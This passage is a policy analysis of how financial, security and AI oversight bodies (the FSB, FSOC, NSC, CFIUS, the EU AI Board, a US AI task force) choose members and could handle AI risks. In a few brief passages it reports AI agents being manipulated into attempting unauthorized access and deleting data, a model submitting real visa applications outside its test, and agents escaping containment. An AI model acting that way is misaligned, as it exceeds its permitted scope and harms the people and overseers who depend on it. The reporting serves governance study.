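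In October 2025, the FSB published a report on how authorities could monitor the use of AI in finance. It found that many authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked comparable data, and it drew attention to banks' dependence on a few suppliers. Singapore's monetary authority then led work on advice for financial firms, and in June 2026 the FSB (2026) asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. The FSB's flexible structure allows one member to lead on a topic it knows, while all members approve the result.

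After the consultation, the FSB added more on AI agents, documentation and suppliers, and it published the final version in October. Four practices cover how a firm governs AI as a whole, and eight cover particular systems, including choosing a model, checking its data, human oversight and managing outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one of the case studies, in which a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

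The FSB's advice is sensible but has limited reach. Its slides from a July event, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), present the practices as a reference for boards and senior managers, not as an international standard. The Federal Reserve belongs to the FSB, but US banking agencies left AI agents out of their own guidance that year. The FSB also did not write the June draft to address the risks of the most advanced models, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026).

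Bailey addressed those models separately in an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He described the models' effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern and asked governments to support safe release and deployment. Finance ministers and central bankers can pass that request on, but they seldom have the power to carry it out. In its summary of the letter, the FSB (2026) promised to consider steps "within its mandate and expertise". Bailey also warned in the letter that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, as Seers reported for Reuters.

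*FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reproduces the FSB's statement that the safe adoption of AI will remain important in its work next year. The statement is limited to the FSB's own responsibility, which is how financial firms use AI. What developers do before a bank receives a model is outside that responsibility, and in many countries no authority oversees it.

### Proposals for a similar board for AI

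Proposals to copy the FSB predate the current AI boom. In 2019, Robert Fay of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Digital Stability Board to coordinate rules for online platforms and data. In 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a version for AI in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.

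The proposed "Geotechnology Stability Board" was one of three new arrangements. A scientific panel would establish the facts, the major AI powers would hold talks modelled on arms control, and the board would deal with disruptions as they happened. National regulators and standard-setting bodies would support the board, as they do the Financial Stability Board, and would pool expertise to prevent an AI crisis or stop it from spreading. The board would also work directly with technology companies, on the grounds that a few of them matter to world stability in the way the largest banks matter to finance.

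Bremmer and Suleyman adapted the term "technoprudential" from "macroprudential" in finance. Macroprudential supervision covers the safety of the whole financial system, because banks that each look sound can still fail together. The analogy suits general-purpose AI models because checking one product at a time can also miss their flaws.

One objection to using the FSB as a model for AI is that the FSB had existing standards and authorities to coordinate. By 2009, bank supervisors had been writing common standards in Basel for more than three decades, and most countries had a central bank, a finance ministry and at least one regulator with legal powers over banks. Bailey's warning about missing systems suggests that AI is far from that position. An AI board could still bring together whoever was available and assess dangers. Peer review would be much harder, because reviewers need agreed rules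 to judge a country against, and the country needs an authority that can act on the findings.

Finance ministries also had a strong common interest, because a banking collapse in New York can destroy savings in Frankfurt. With AI, governments may value a lead over their rivals more than shared safety. Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical benefits of AI to make states less willing to regulate it, and ask how an international body could persuade them to take part. The American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 fits that worry, since one government made the decision and others learned of the consequences.

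It is easy to overstate how much more governments' interests align in finance than in AI. Shared interests did not keep Fortis together or bring Basel III fully into force, and the FSB's members include both China and Russia. Governments also share some interests in AI, since their hospitals and power grids run much of the same software and all of them lose if criminals can break into it. But a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to attackers, so a government may hesitate to share it with a rival even if repairing them would make both safer. Central banks share sensitive information too, but rarely anything that another member could use as a weapon.

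The lack of supervisors is the more serious obstacle, but governments can act on it without waiting for an agreement. Each could make an existing authority responsible for general-purpose models, and a board could then start with the countries that had done so. The board could also borrow a stronger penalty from the Financial Action Task Force, one of the precedents that Ho and colleagues cite for their proposed AI standards body. The task force evaluates countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere treat customers from listed countries with more caution, so a listed country loses money as well as reputation. An AI equivalent would need a similar penalty, perhaps restrictions on access to models or chips, and the governments that control those would have to agree to impose it.

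Even a well-designed copy of the FSB would need a way to bring finance and health regulators together. In FSB documents, "sectors" usually means parts of finance such as banking, insurance and investment funds. The regulators of these sectors often disagree, but they share the goal of financial stability and use similar measures of loss, and their national finance ministry has an interest in all of them. A bank supervisor and a hospital regulator have much less in common. They track different harms, financial losses and patient injuries, and usually answer to different ministers.

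Under the FSB's charter, the chair can invite a non-member to a plenary meeting and a working group can include outsiders, so a health regulator could in principle attend when the FSB discusses a model that hospitals also use. If that model misread figures in both loan papers and patients' notes, a bank that follows the 12 practices might catch the errors in its tests and tell its supervisor, who could raise them with the FSB's committee on vulnerabilities. But the health regulator would need to hear about the fault before anyone thought to invite it, and the FSB's procedures do not make anyone responsible for telling it.

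## How do United States interagency councils decide who takes part?

Three American interagency councils have different rules on who takes part. Congress fixed the seats on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, so adding a voting member takes a new law. Congress also set the core membership of the National Security Council, but the President can add members and a White House adviser decides whom to invite. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) screens foreign purchases of American companies, and agencies outside its standing membership join when a purchase involves their field. Of the three, CFIUS comes closest to solving the problem at the Financial Stability Board, where nobody has to tell a missing authority that a question concerns it.

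### Seats that only Congress can change

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), Congress meant the Oversight Council to close gaps between the federal financial regulators that some observers blamed for the regulators' weak response to threats before the 2008 crisis. Under the U.S. Code's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*, the council has ten voting members. The Treasury Secretary is the chair. Eight others are the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the consumer finance bureau, the housing finance agency, and the agencies for national banks, deposit insurance, commodity futures and credit unions. The tenth is an insurance expert whom the President appoints for six years with the Senate's consent. No federal agency regulates insurance in general, so without this seat no voting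 member would need to understand insurance, which was AIG's main business.

Another five members advise without voting. Two run Treasury offices, one for financial research and one for insurance. The others are a state insurance commissioner, a state banking supervisor and a state securities commissioner, whom their fellow state officials choose for two years. The chair can exclude these five from a meeting only if the member agencies vote to do so, and only to protect confidential supervisory information. The Oversight Council has to meet at least once a quarter, and a majority of members can call a meeting if the chair doesn't.

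The Oversight Council's strongest power is to designate a nonbank financial company, which places the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The U.S. Code requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair's, which means seven votes when every seat is filled. The Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council, can therefore block any designation alone, and so can any four other members together.

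The Oversight Council designated AIG in 2013 and released it in 2017. In 2014, it designated another insurer, MetLife, which sued. A federal judge threw out that designation in 2016, partly because the Council had not weighed the costs. GAO found in *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) that the Council had designated companies only between 2012 and 2014 and formally recommended tougher standards for a financial activity just once, in 2012.

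Changes of government have since made it harder or easier to designate a company, but the Council's seats have stayed the same. In March 2026, the Council proposed to scrap the Biden administration's 2023 guidance and largely return to the first Trump administration's approach, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). Under the proposal, it would first try to address a risky activity across all the firms involved, and would designate a single company only if that failed. It would also have to weigh costs and benefits and estimate how likely the company was to get into trouble, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) explains. In July, the inspectors general of the financial agencies sent Bessent their audit of the designation process, but it covered the 2023 version, which the Council was already proposing to replace.

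Fixed membership hasn't eliminated blind spots either. In 2012, GAO warned that individual member agencies might be badly placed to judge which threats would benefit from joint discussion. A bank supervisor may know about a risk without knowing that it matters to the SEC. GAO wanted the Council to collect and share key risk indicators so that it could spot common problems without relying on someone to raise them. A later GAO review found that limits on sharing data left no "reasonable assurance" that the Council received all the information it needed, according to Federal Times' *GAO says financial regulatory structure needs untangling*.

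*A Perilous Path to Financial Stability* (2014), a legal commentary in The Regulatory Review, reports complaints that the Council was not open enough about how it designated companies, which matters because designation is expensive for them. In 2023, GAO repeated an earlier concern that the Council is meant to respond to threats to the whole financial system but relies on nonbinding recommendations. Council staff thought the annual recommendations could address most risks. GAO also found that the Council had no systematic way of reviewing its own effectiveness, and the Treasury only partly agreed that it needed one.

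### Four meetings about AI

The law lets the Oversight Council look at risks to financial stability that arise outside finance, so it could examine a fault in a general-purpose model. From March to May 2026, the Council's office in the Treasury and the Treasury's AI Transformation Office held four roundtables on AI. Participants came from banks, asset managers, insurers, operators of payment and clearing systems, technology firms and regulators.

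| Date | Subject | What participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Strategy and governance | Out-of-date expectations for checking generative AI, and for human control of AI agents |
| 7 April | Value and efficiency | Uses such as investment advice, and a shared testing environment |
| 27 April | Cybersecurity and risk | Inconsistent incident reporting, and suppliers that add AI without telling their customers |
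| 19 May | Financial stability and economic security | Partnerships across sectors, and who is liable when AI agents buy things |

The Treasury held its second roundtable, a public discussion of AI, on the same day that Bessent and Powell summoned the bank chiefs to an urgent private meeting about Mythos. The two meetings had different guest lists. The Treasury's summary of the roundtable covers productivity, investment advice and back-office work, but not Mythos. This isn't evidence that anyone ignored the warning, because the Treasury had settled on the roundtable's subject by early March.

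The Treasury did not publish the names of ordinary guests. The regulators it named as speakers, from the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency, all oversee finance, and its list of guests does not mention hospitals or health authorities. In these summaries, "cross-sector" mostly means banks talking to insurers and technology firms. But participants in the third roundtable asked for groups to share data on AI-related cyber risks across sectors, and those in the fourth recommended that public-private partnerships on AI be cross-sectoral.

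The purpose of the series also affected what the Treasury heard. The Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) describes the series as support for an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. People invited to discuss barriers will mostly do so, and participants largely asked for flexible rules and clearer expectations. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the Council, argued that reluctance to innovate can itself threaten financial stability, which is reasonable, especially if attackers adopt AI faster than banks do. At the last roundtable, Comptroller Jonathan Gould said the banking agencies' newly revised guidance on models was not meant to cover generative or agentic AI, the subjects on which firms had asked for help in March.

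The Council could bring in a health official without a new law, because it can appoint technical committees that include outsiders. It also has an AI working group, which is supposed to use what the Treasury learned at the roundtables. But someone at the Treasury or another member agency would have to think of inviting one.

### The National Security Advisor's guest list

The National Security Council advises the President on questions that combine foreign, military and domestic policy. By law, its members are the President, the Vice President, the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Energy, and the director of the White House pandemic office. Trump's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (White House, 2025) added the Attorney General, the Interior Secretary, the White House Chief of Staff and the National Security Advisor. The Secretaries of Health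 and Commerce are not members, although Commerce later imposed the controls on Anthropic's models.

A seat in law doesn't guarantee that anyone will fill it, as the staff cuts at the pandemic office showed.

When the National Security Council deals with homeland security, it meets as the Homeland Security Council, and the Secretary of Homeland Security and the President's Homeland Security Advisor join as members. The National Security Advisor and the Homeland Security Advisor agree in advance which topics go to which configuration, and a single staff serves both. The Council of the EU has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals could plausibly go to either configuration, so the two advisers would have to decide together.

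Within these rules, the National Security Advisor decides who attends each meeting, and the Homeland Security Advisor does so for homeland security. Trump's memorandum directs them to consider how relevant each person is, the need for secrecy, staffing and "other considerations", which lets them weigh almost any factor. Members may propose agenda items, but the advisor decides whether to include them.

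Invitations matter most in the Principals Committee, where cabinet-level officials meet without the President. The committee can settle a question if every voting attendee supports the same option or formally abstains. If someone objects, the question goes to the full Council, so a department head must be present to block a decision. For example, if the committee discussed withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on and the adviser did not invite the Health Secretary, the others could reach a valid consensus without the Secretary.

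A secretary who was not invited could not easily challenge the minutes either. A voting attendee who thinks the minutes are wrong has three business days to complain in writing, and can appeal to the White House Chief of Staff, whose decision is final. The memorandum gives no such right to someone who missed the meeting because they were not invited.

The Principals Committee sits above a committee of deputies and a set of policy coordination committees, which do most of the daily work. National Security Council staff chair the coordination committees and invite departments "where appropriate". If a department misses these early meetings, the others may work out the options before its secretary hears of them.

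The last several administrations have each released some version of the memorandum that sets these rules (Schulman, 2017, *President Trump's National Security Council*). In January 2017, Trump gave his chief strategist, Steve Bannon, a regular place on the Principals Committee. The country's top military officer and its intelligence director lost their guaranteed places and would attend only when someone else judged that the subject fell within their responsibilities. Former officials objected that almost every national security question falls within them. In April, Trump replaced the memorandum, removed Bannon and restored the other two as regular attendees.

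There is a good case for letting one person control the list of attendees. A small meeting can move quickly and keep secrets, and the President is entitled to take advice from anyone he likes. The UK's COBR works in much the same way.

### A lead agency for each purchase

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) began in 1975 and now works under a statute. Its report for 2025 lists nine standing members: the Treasury, which chairs it; the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security; and the White House trade and science offices. The Director of National Intelligence and the Labor Department are members ex officio, and five other White House offices observe.

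The Department of Agriculture is a member of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) only for purchases that involve farmland, agricultural biotechnology or the farming industry. Congress made this rule in a 2024 spending law, and a bill described in *House Report 119-129* would add a similar one to the statute that governs CFIUS. The Treasury decides whether a case qualifies, but must do so in coordination with the Agriculture Secretary. This is better protection than the National Security Council offers, because the department has a say in whether a topic concerns it. In July 2025, the two departments also agreed to share more information about foreign investment in farmland, which Agriculture needs to know when to raise a concern.

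Other departments have no such rule. CFIUS consults HHS, the federal health department, or the Department of Transportation when it needs to. *Executive Order 13456* (2008) also lets the President or the Treasury Secretary make any department a member for a particular case.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a foreign fund wants to buy the American company that makes the hospital's note-taker. The company holds patients' records, a kind of sensitive data that concerns CFIUS.

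The buyer and the company first decide whether to file. Filing is voluntary for most purchases, but they may have to file in this case if a foreign government has a substantial interest in the fund. They can send a full notice or a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. If they send nothing, CFIUS can still open a review. In 2025, its staff identified thousands of unreported deals that might qualify, looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings on nine.

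The Treasury then names a lead agency to work on the case with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. In a case about patients' records, it might choose the Justice Department and would probably consult HHS. Any member may make its own inquiries, but must talk to the two companies through the lead agency or with it present. The lead agency must keep the other members informed and tell the chair before it does anything important. The companies therefore deal with only one or two agencies, but the other members can still object.

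CFIUS has 45 days for its first review. If one member tells the chair that the purchase threatens national security and that the threat has not been resolved, CFIUS must open an investigation, which can last another 45 days. HHS could force an investigation alone if it were a member for the case, but if CFIUS only consulted it, it would have to persuade a member to do so.

An agency that wants to impose conditions must first describe in writing the threat, the company's weaknesses and the possible consequences. If the other members agree, the lead agency negotiates with the companies. It might require them to keep patients' records in the United States and give only approved people access to them. Requiring this analysis before anyone approaches the company makes it harder for an agency to use the case to pursue unrelated demands.

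If the members cannot agree on whether the President should block the purchase, the order requires them to send the question to the President, who then has 15 days to decide. In extraordinary circumstances, the head of the lead agency can also ask the Treasury to extend the investigation by 15 days, according to CFIUS. The process therefore takes at most about 120 days from the start of the review, unless the companies withdraw the notice and file again, which restarts it.

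If the purchase goes ahead with conditions, the Treasury and at least one other agency monitor whether the companies meet them. The agencies can inspect sites, require outside audits and recommend penalties. CFIUS doesn't normally reopen a case it has cleared, but it can if the companies misled it or seriously broke the conditions.

### What CFIUS did in 2025, and what critics say

CFIUS handled 347 cases in 2025 (140 declarations and 207 full notices), up from 325 in 2024. It cleared 67% of the cases within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting the more than 120 days when lapses in government funding paused the deadlines. It investigated 114 of the notices.

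Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51, often to gain time to consider conditions. They abandoned the other ten purchases. In seven of those cases, either conditions could not resolve the security concerns or the companies would not accept the conditions. CFIUS adopted conditions or other protective measures in 25 cases, and the President blocked two purchases. Over ten years, nine of 2,263 notices ended in a presidential decision, so the agencies nearly always reach a result without one.

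CFIUS's monitoring looks weaker. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was responsible for checking 234 sets of conditions, and its agencies made 40 site visits that year. They had made 79 in 2024, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. The funding lapses and staff shortages that CFIUS reported may explain some of the drop, and an agency assigned to monitor a company can do little without staff to send.

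The most common complaint about CFIUS is its secrecy. The legal scholar Zaring points out that it neither discloses its deliberations nor explains its decisions. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because the law requires CFIUS to keep companies' information confidential and companies would otherwise be slower to share it. But outsiders cannot check whether the Treasury chose a suitable lead agency or left out a department that should have joined. The public report shows that seven agencies signed the 15 agreements under which CFIUS cleared purchases, so different agencies do take part, but it does not show which agency led which case.

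Investors also find CFIUS unpredictable. Takiguchi (2026), in a law journal note, blames the committee's aggressive use of its authority. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that more companies abandoned purchases over security concerns in 2025. Both criticisms come from the investors' side, and a committee that protects national security will sometimes have to disappoint investors. Still, companies can't learn much from past cases if CFIUS never explains its decisions.

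The main lesson of CFIUS for AI is that choosing the right agencies depends on what companies file. The Treasury can pick a lead agency and bring in HHS because a company has described its business before the sale goes through. A fault in a general-purpose model comes with no such description. An AI body that worked like CFIUS would need developers to report new models, or serious incidents, with enough detail about their customers to show which regulators to involve.

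### How the three compare

| | Oversight Council | National Security Council | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members? | Congress fixes the seats, and state officials choose three members without votes | Congress fixes a core, the President adds members and the advisers choose who attends | Congress and the President fix the standing members, and the Treasury names the lead agency and can add others |
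| Who can block? | The Treasury Secretary, or any four voting members, can block a designation | One voting attendee can stop the Principals Committee from deciding, but the President has the last word | One member can force an investigation, but only the President can prohibit a purchase |
| Who keeps the records? | The Council, which publishes minutes and an annual report | The Executive Secretary, under rules that keep presidential records closed for years | The Treasury and the lead agencies, mostly in confidence |
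| Who answers to Congress? | The Treasury Secretary testifies, and every voting member signs a yearly statement | Nobody for the Council as a whole, since the Senate does not confirm the National Security Advisor | The Treasury sends a yearly report, and the lead agency prepares a notice or report on each completed case |

Each year, every voting member of the Oversight Council must tell Congress in writing either that the government and industry are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or what more they should do. This unusual safeguard gives a member who loses an argument inside the Council a formal way to tell Congress about it. The Health Secretary has no equivalent right to report to Congress after a Principals Committee meeting, and may not even know that the meeting took place.

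### Independence after the Supreme Court's rulings

Congress used to protect the members of many regulatory commissions from dismissal. The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, let the President remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the President can now remove the heads of most independent agencies at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious because the Court ruled only on the FTC, but it regards similar protections elsewhere as legally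 shaky.

The ruling changes little for the National Security Council or CFIUS, whose members already worked for the President. It matters more for the Oversight Council, where the heads of several regulatory commissions vote. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The case arose when Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook over alleged false statements in mortgage documents, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*. The Federal Reserve's chair is therefore the only one of the Council's ten voting members whose protection from removal the Court has upheld.

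This makes it easier for the President to push a designation through or to keep members quiet. A regulator who could be fired for signing a statement telling Congress that the government is doing too little is less likely to sign it. It doesn't give the President a new way to stop a designation, because the Treasury Secretary could always refuse to vote for one.

The state officials are now the most securely independent members of the Council, because the President can neither choose nor dismiss them. They cannot vote, but they can attend meetings, ask questions and bring what they learn back to their states, within the limits of confidentiality.

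Congress can still set procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. On a commission whose seats are split between the parties, a higher voting threshold forces the majority to win over someone from the other party. It would do less on a council like this one, because the members are agency heads, whom the President usually chooses. These rules can also delay or block an agency's actions.

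An AI commission like the one Sunstein proposes, with power to make rules and impose penalties, would probably have members the President could dismiss at will. The Court treated both activities as executive power, but declined to say exactly where executive power ends. A body that only tested models and published its findings might therefore still have members protected from dismissal, although that will be uncertain until a court decides. State officials could also sit on it, as they do on the Oversight Council, but the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers would probably limit them to giving advice.

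## Who sits on the AI oversight bodies created so far?

Several government bodies already bring different authorities or specialists together on AI, though Congress has not created an AI commission. The same national representatives attend every meeting of the European AI Board, and specialists work in sub-groups. The US Super Intelligence Force divides topics among its leaders. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has four fixed members, who invite others. The US Digital Health Advisory Committee adds temporary voting members for each meeting.

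### The European AI Board

The AI Act created the European Artificial Intelligence Board to advise the Commission and member states and help them apply the law consistently. According to the European Commission's *Article 65* page, each state appoints one representative for three years, renewable once. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, attends as an observer. The AI Office also attends without a vote, but it has a good deal of influence because it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda.

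One of the states' representatives chairs the Board. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that the states were still taking turns in late 2025 because plans to elect a chair had stalled. Cyprus was likely to chair the Board in the first half of 2026.

A country sends different ministers to the Council of the EU depending on the subject, but the same person represents it on the AI Board for a three-year term, whatever the topic. That gives representatives time to get to know the issues and each other. But few people understand both credit scoring and medical devices, so the AI Act requires each representative to have the power to coordinate their country's authorities and collect information from them. Ireland's representative, for instance, has to speak for 13 authorities.

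This can work well when the question is clear and there is time to answer it. For a survey on technical standards, each delegation consulted its authorities, industry and outside experts and sent back one reply, according to the European Commission. It's less likely to work for a vague suspicion. If a hospital regulator thinks an AI product is making odd mistakes, it has to consider the matter worth passing to its country's representative, who then has to consider it worth raising in Brussels. The Board has also met only about four times a year, most recently on 18 November 2026.

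The Board can invite other authorities and experts to meetings, case by case, when an issue is relevant to them. As at the Financial Stability Board, someone must first recognise that the issue is relevant to those outsiders.

Sub-groups do the more specialised work, and the Act requires two of them. One is for market surveillance authorities, which check that AI systems on sale follow the rules. The other is for the authorities that approve notified bodies, the organisations that test certain products before sale. The market surveillance group looks like the best place in the EU for a bank supervisor and a medical device regulator to discover a shared problem, because the Act makes both market surveillance authorities in their own fields. Size could be a difficulty, since the group would need room for 351 authorities if every member state had as many as Ireland.

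The Board can also create other sub-groups, and has one on how the AI Act fits with other EU laws. The 2025 call for members let each state name several substitutes to attend depending on the topic. A state could therefore send a product-safety lawyer to one meeting and a data protection specialist to the next without gaining an extra seat. This is the clearest case on the Board of attendance that changes by topic under a preset rule.

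The sub-group on medical devices has gone furthest in working with sector regulators. Together with the new-technologies group of the Medical Device Coordination Group, where national device regulators meet, it wrote answers to common questions about how the AI Act and the device rules apply to the same product. The two groups were in effect a joint configuration, and manufacturers can use the answers they wrote. Their task was easier than an emergency would be, because the overlap was obvious from the text of the laws and nobody had to decide what to do about a particular product. The Commission's list of documents that the Board has endorsed includes no equivalent for banking.

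Companies and civil society are represented on a separate body, the Advisory Forum. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The forum can set up its own sub-groups, and its representatives may observe the Board's sub-groups. It has five permanent members, none of which is a health or financial authority.

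### Who supervises whom under the AI Act

The Board only advises. The AI Office and the national authorities can investigate and penalise companies, and the Act divides these powers between them according to the product and who made it.

| What needs supervising | Main supervisor |
|---|---|
| The general-purpose model itself | The AI Office |
| A bank's system for scoring loan applicants | The national financial supervisor |
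| A medical device that contains AI | The national medical device authority |
| Facial recognition that police use | Usually the national data protection authority |

The rule for finance in Article 74 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and only when a financial firm sells or uses them in direct connection with its financial services. A system that scores loan applicants qualifies. An assistant that explains mortgage rules to a bank's staff probably isn't high-risk. A tool that screens the bank's job applicants isn't directly connected with its financial services, so another authority supervises it. One bank could therefore have two supervisors for its AI under the Act.

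A state can also choose a different authority for financial firms if it ensures coordination with the financial supervisor. The Act requires national supervisors of eurozone banks to pass on any findings relevant to the European Central Bank's own supervision, but it has no similar rule requiring a financial supervisor to tell a medical device authority about a fault in a shared model.

Hospitals have a similar gap in oversight. Device regulators are responsible for software with a medical purpose, such as suggesting a diagnosis. Note-taking software that only writes down what a doctor says may not count as a medical device. If it doesn't, device regulators would not be responsible for a mistake it makes in a drug dose.

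A national authority investigating a high-risk system may need information about the underlying model, which a foreign developer might refuse to provide. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the authority can ask the AI Office, the only EU body with powers over the model. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. These requests could also help the AI Office notice a pattern, because it would receive them from both a bank supervisor and a device regulator if they were investigating systems built on the same model. However, an authority has to suspect the model before it makes a request.

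Incident reports also go to different bodies. The supplier of a high-risk system reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, while developers of the most powerful models report to the AI Office. If a flaw in one model harmed patients in Spain and borrowers in Poland, the two national authorities might each receive a report about a product, while the AI Office heard nothing from the model's developer because the developer didn't know about the harm.

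The 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, shift more supervision to the AI Office. The 2024 text already gave the office powers over an AI system when the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Commission's proposal for the amendments made the office the only supervisor of such systems, except those in medical devices and other regulated products. It also put AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines under the office's supervision.

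This change makes sense because a national authority examining a developer's own chatbot would mostly be examining the model, which the AI Office already oversees. But it also means that a tool's supervisor depends on whether the company selling the tool developed the model. Suppose two companies sell nearly identical tools for screening job applicants, both built on a model that one of them developed. The AI Office would supervise the developer's tool, and a national authority would supervise the other. The two supervisors might reach different conclusions about the same flaw, and only the AI Office could examine the model directly.

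### The US Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a few days after he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists its members. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also serve. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks advise from outside government.

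None of these seven officials runs a health agency or a regulator that supervises banks. Bessent comes closest on finance, since he chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council and could raise a question there. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has no power over banks and generally none over non-profits, which include many hospitals. It could pursue an AI developer for misleading its customers, but could do little about how a bank or a non-profit hospital uses the product.

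People who are not members also attend meetings. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined a meeting in mid-November. This is weak evidence, since Emergent is a software company with a news page, but its list has no health official either. CISA is also not a member.

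The government has brought a health agency into AI work before. In November 2024, the Biden administration created the TRAINS task force to test AI models for national security risks. Its first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health, according to ExecutiveGov. The institutes do medical research and don't regulate hospitals, so they would not have known much about faulty AI note-takers, but they could have judged whether a model gives dangerous help with biology. The new task force also wants to know that.

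The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority and no budget, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its influence comes from the offices its members hold. Ferguson, for example, can open an investigation. The task force can only ask officials outside the group to use powers its members lack, such as the export controls that Lutnick used against Anthropic.

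The group adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October 2026. It is supposed to report within 120 days, by 12 February 2027, on the technology's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles reports of security breaches. Under the charter, as quoted by Riley, the group is to plan for threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

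The leaders then divided up the work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) and *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) describe parts of the arrangement.

| Topic | Who leads |
|---|---|
| The safety accord with AI companies | Clayton, with Cairncross |
| Reports of breaches and other incidents | Michael |
| Law enforcement and consumer protection | Ferguson |
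| Infrastructure and jobs | Kupor |
| A report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models | The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology |

Trump chose the leaders first and the topics had to fit them, whereas a variable-composition body chooses its members to fit each topic. Ferguson's topic suits him well and Michael's suits him reasonably well, but infrastructure is an odd subject for the head of a personnel office, especially when CISA's whole job is to protect it. No one in the group leads on biosecurity. The science advisers can explain the danger, but none of the officials who receive their report will come from the department that runs the public health response to an outbreak.

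### What the task force has asked companies to report

The group's first case was an episode that Anthropic reported itself. The company was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department did not process any of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

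The task force's leaders responded by telling developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The members named in October included nobody from the State Department, although the incident involved its website. The closest was Rice, who left the department in 2009.

Michael is designing a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The day after he got that task, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

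Companies have reason to be careful about what they tell this group. According to Stan, Ferguson's agency was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, because AI agents had escaped their containment systems during tests. Ferguson, who also attended the signing of the safety accord, is a partner in the reporting scheme but could use a report as evidence. At the November meeting, according to Emergent, officials advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents, for at least the next 12 months. A Newsroom America listing of updates from the think tank CSIS confirms that the task force made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks.

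This was a sensible trade if it produces reports the government would otherwise never see. Aviation regulators have long used similar protections to encourage pilots to report their own mistakes. But other agencies, possibly including health and financial regulators that did not help make the recommendation, may lose some ability to act on what they learn.

Michael's system could also supply the reports an AI version of CFIUS would need, if developers had to say which sectors use a faulty model. But the examples so far are about security, so, as with Gold Eagle, a model that quietly misreads loan papers and patients' notes might never come up.

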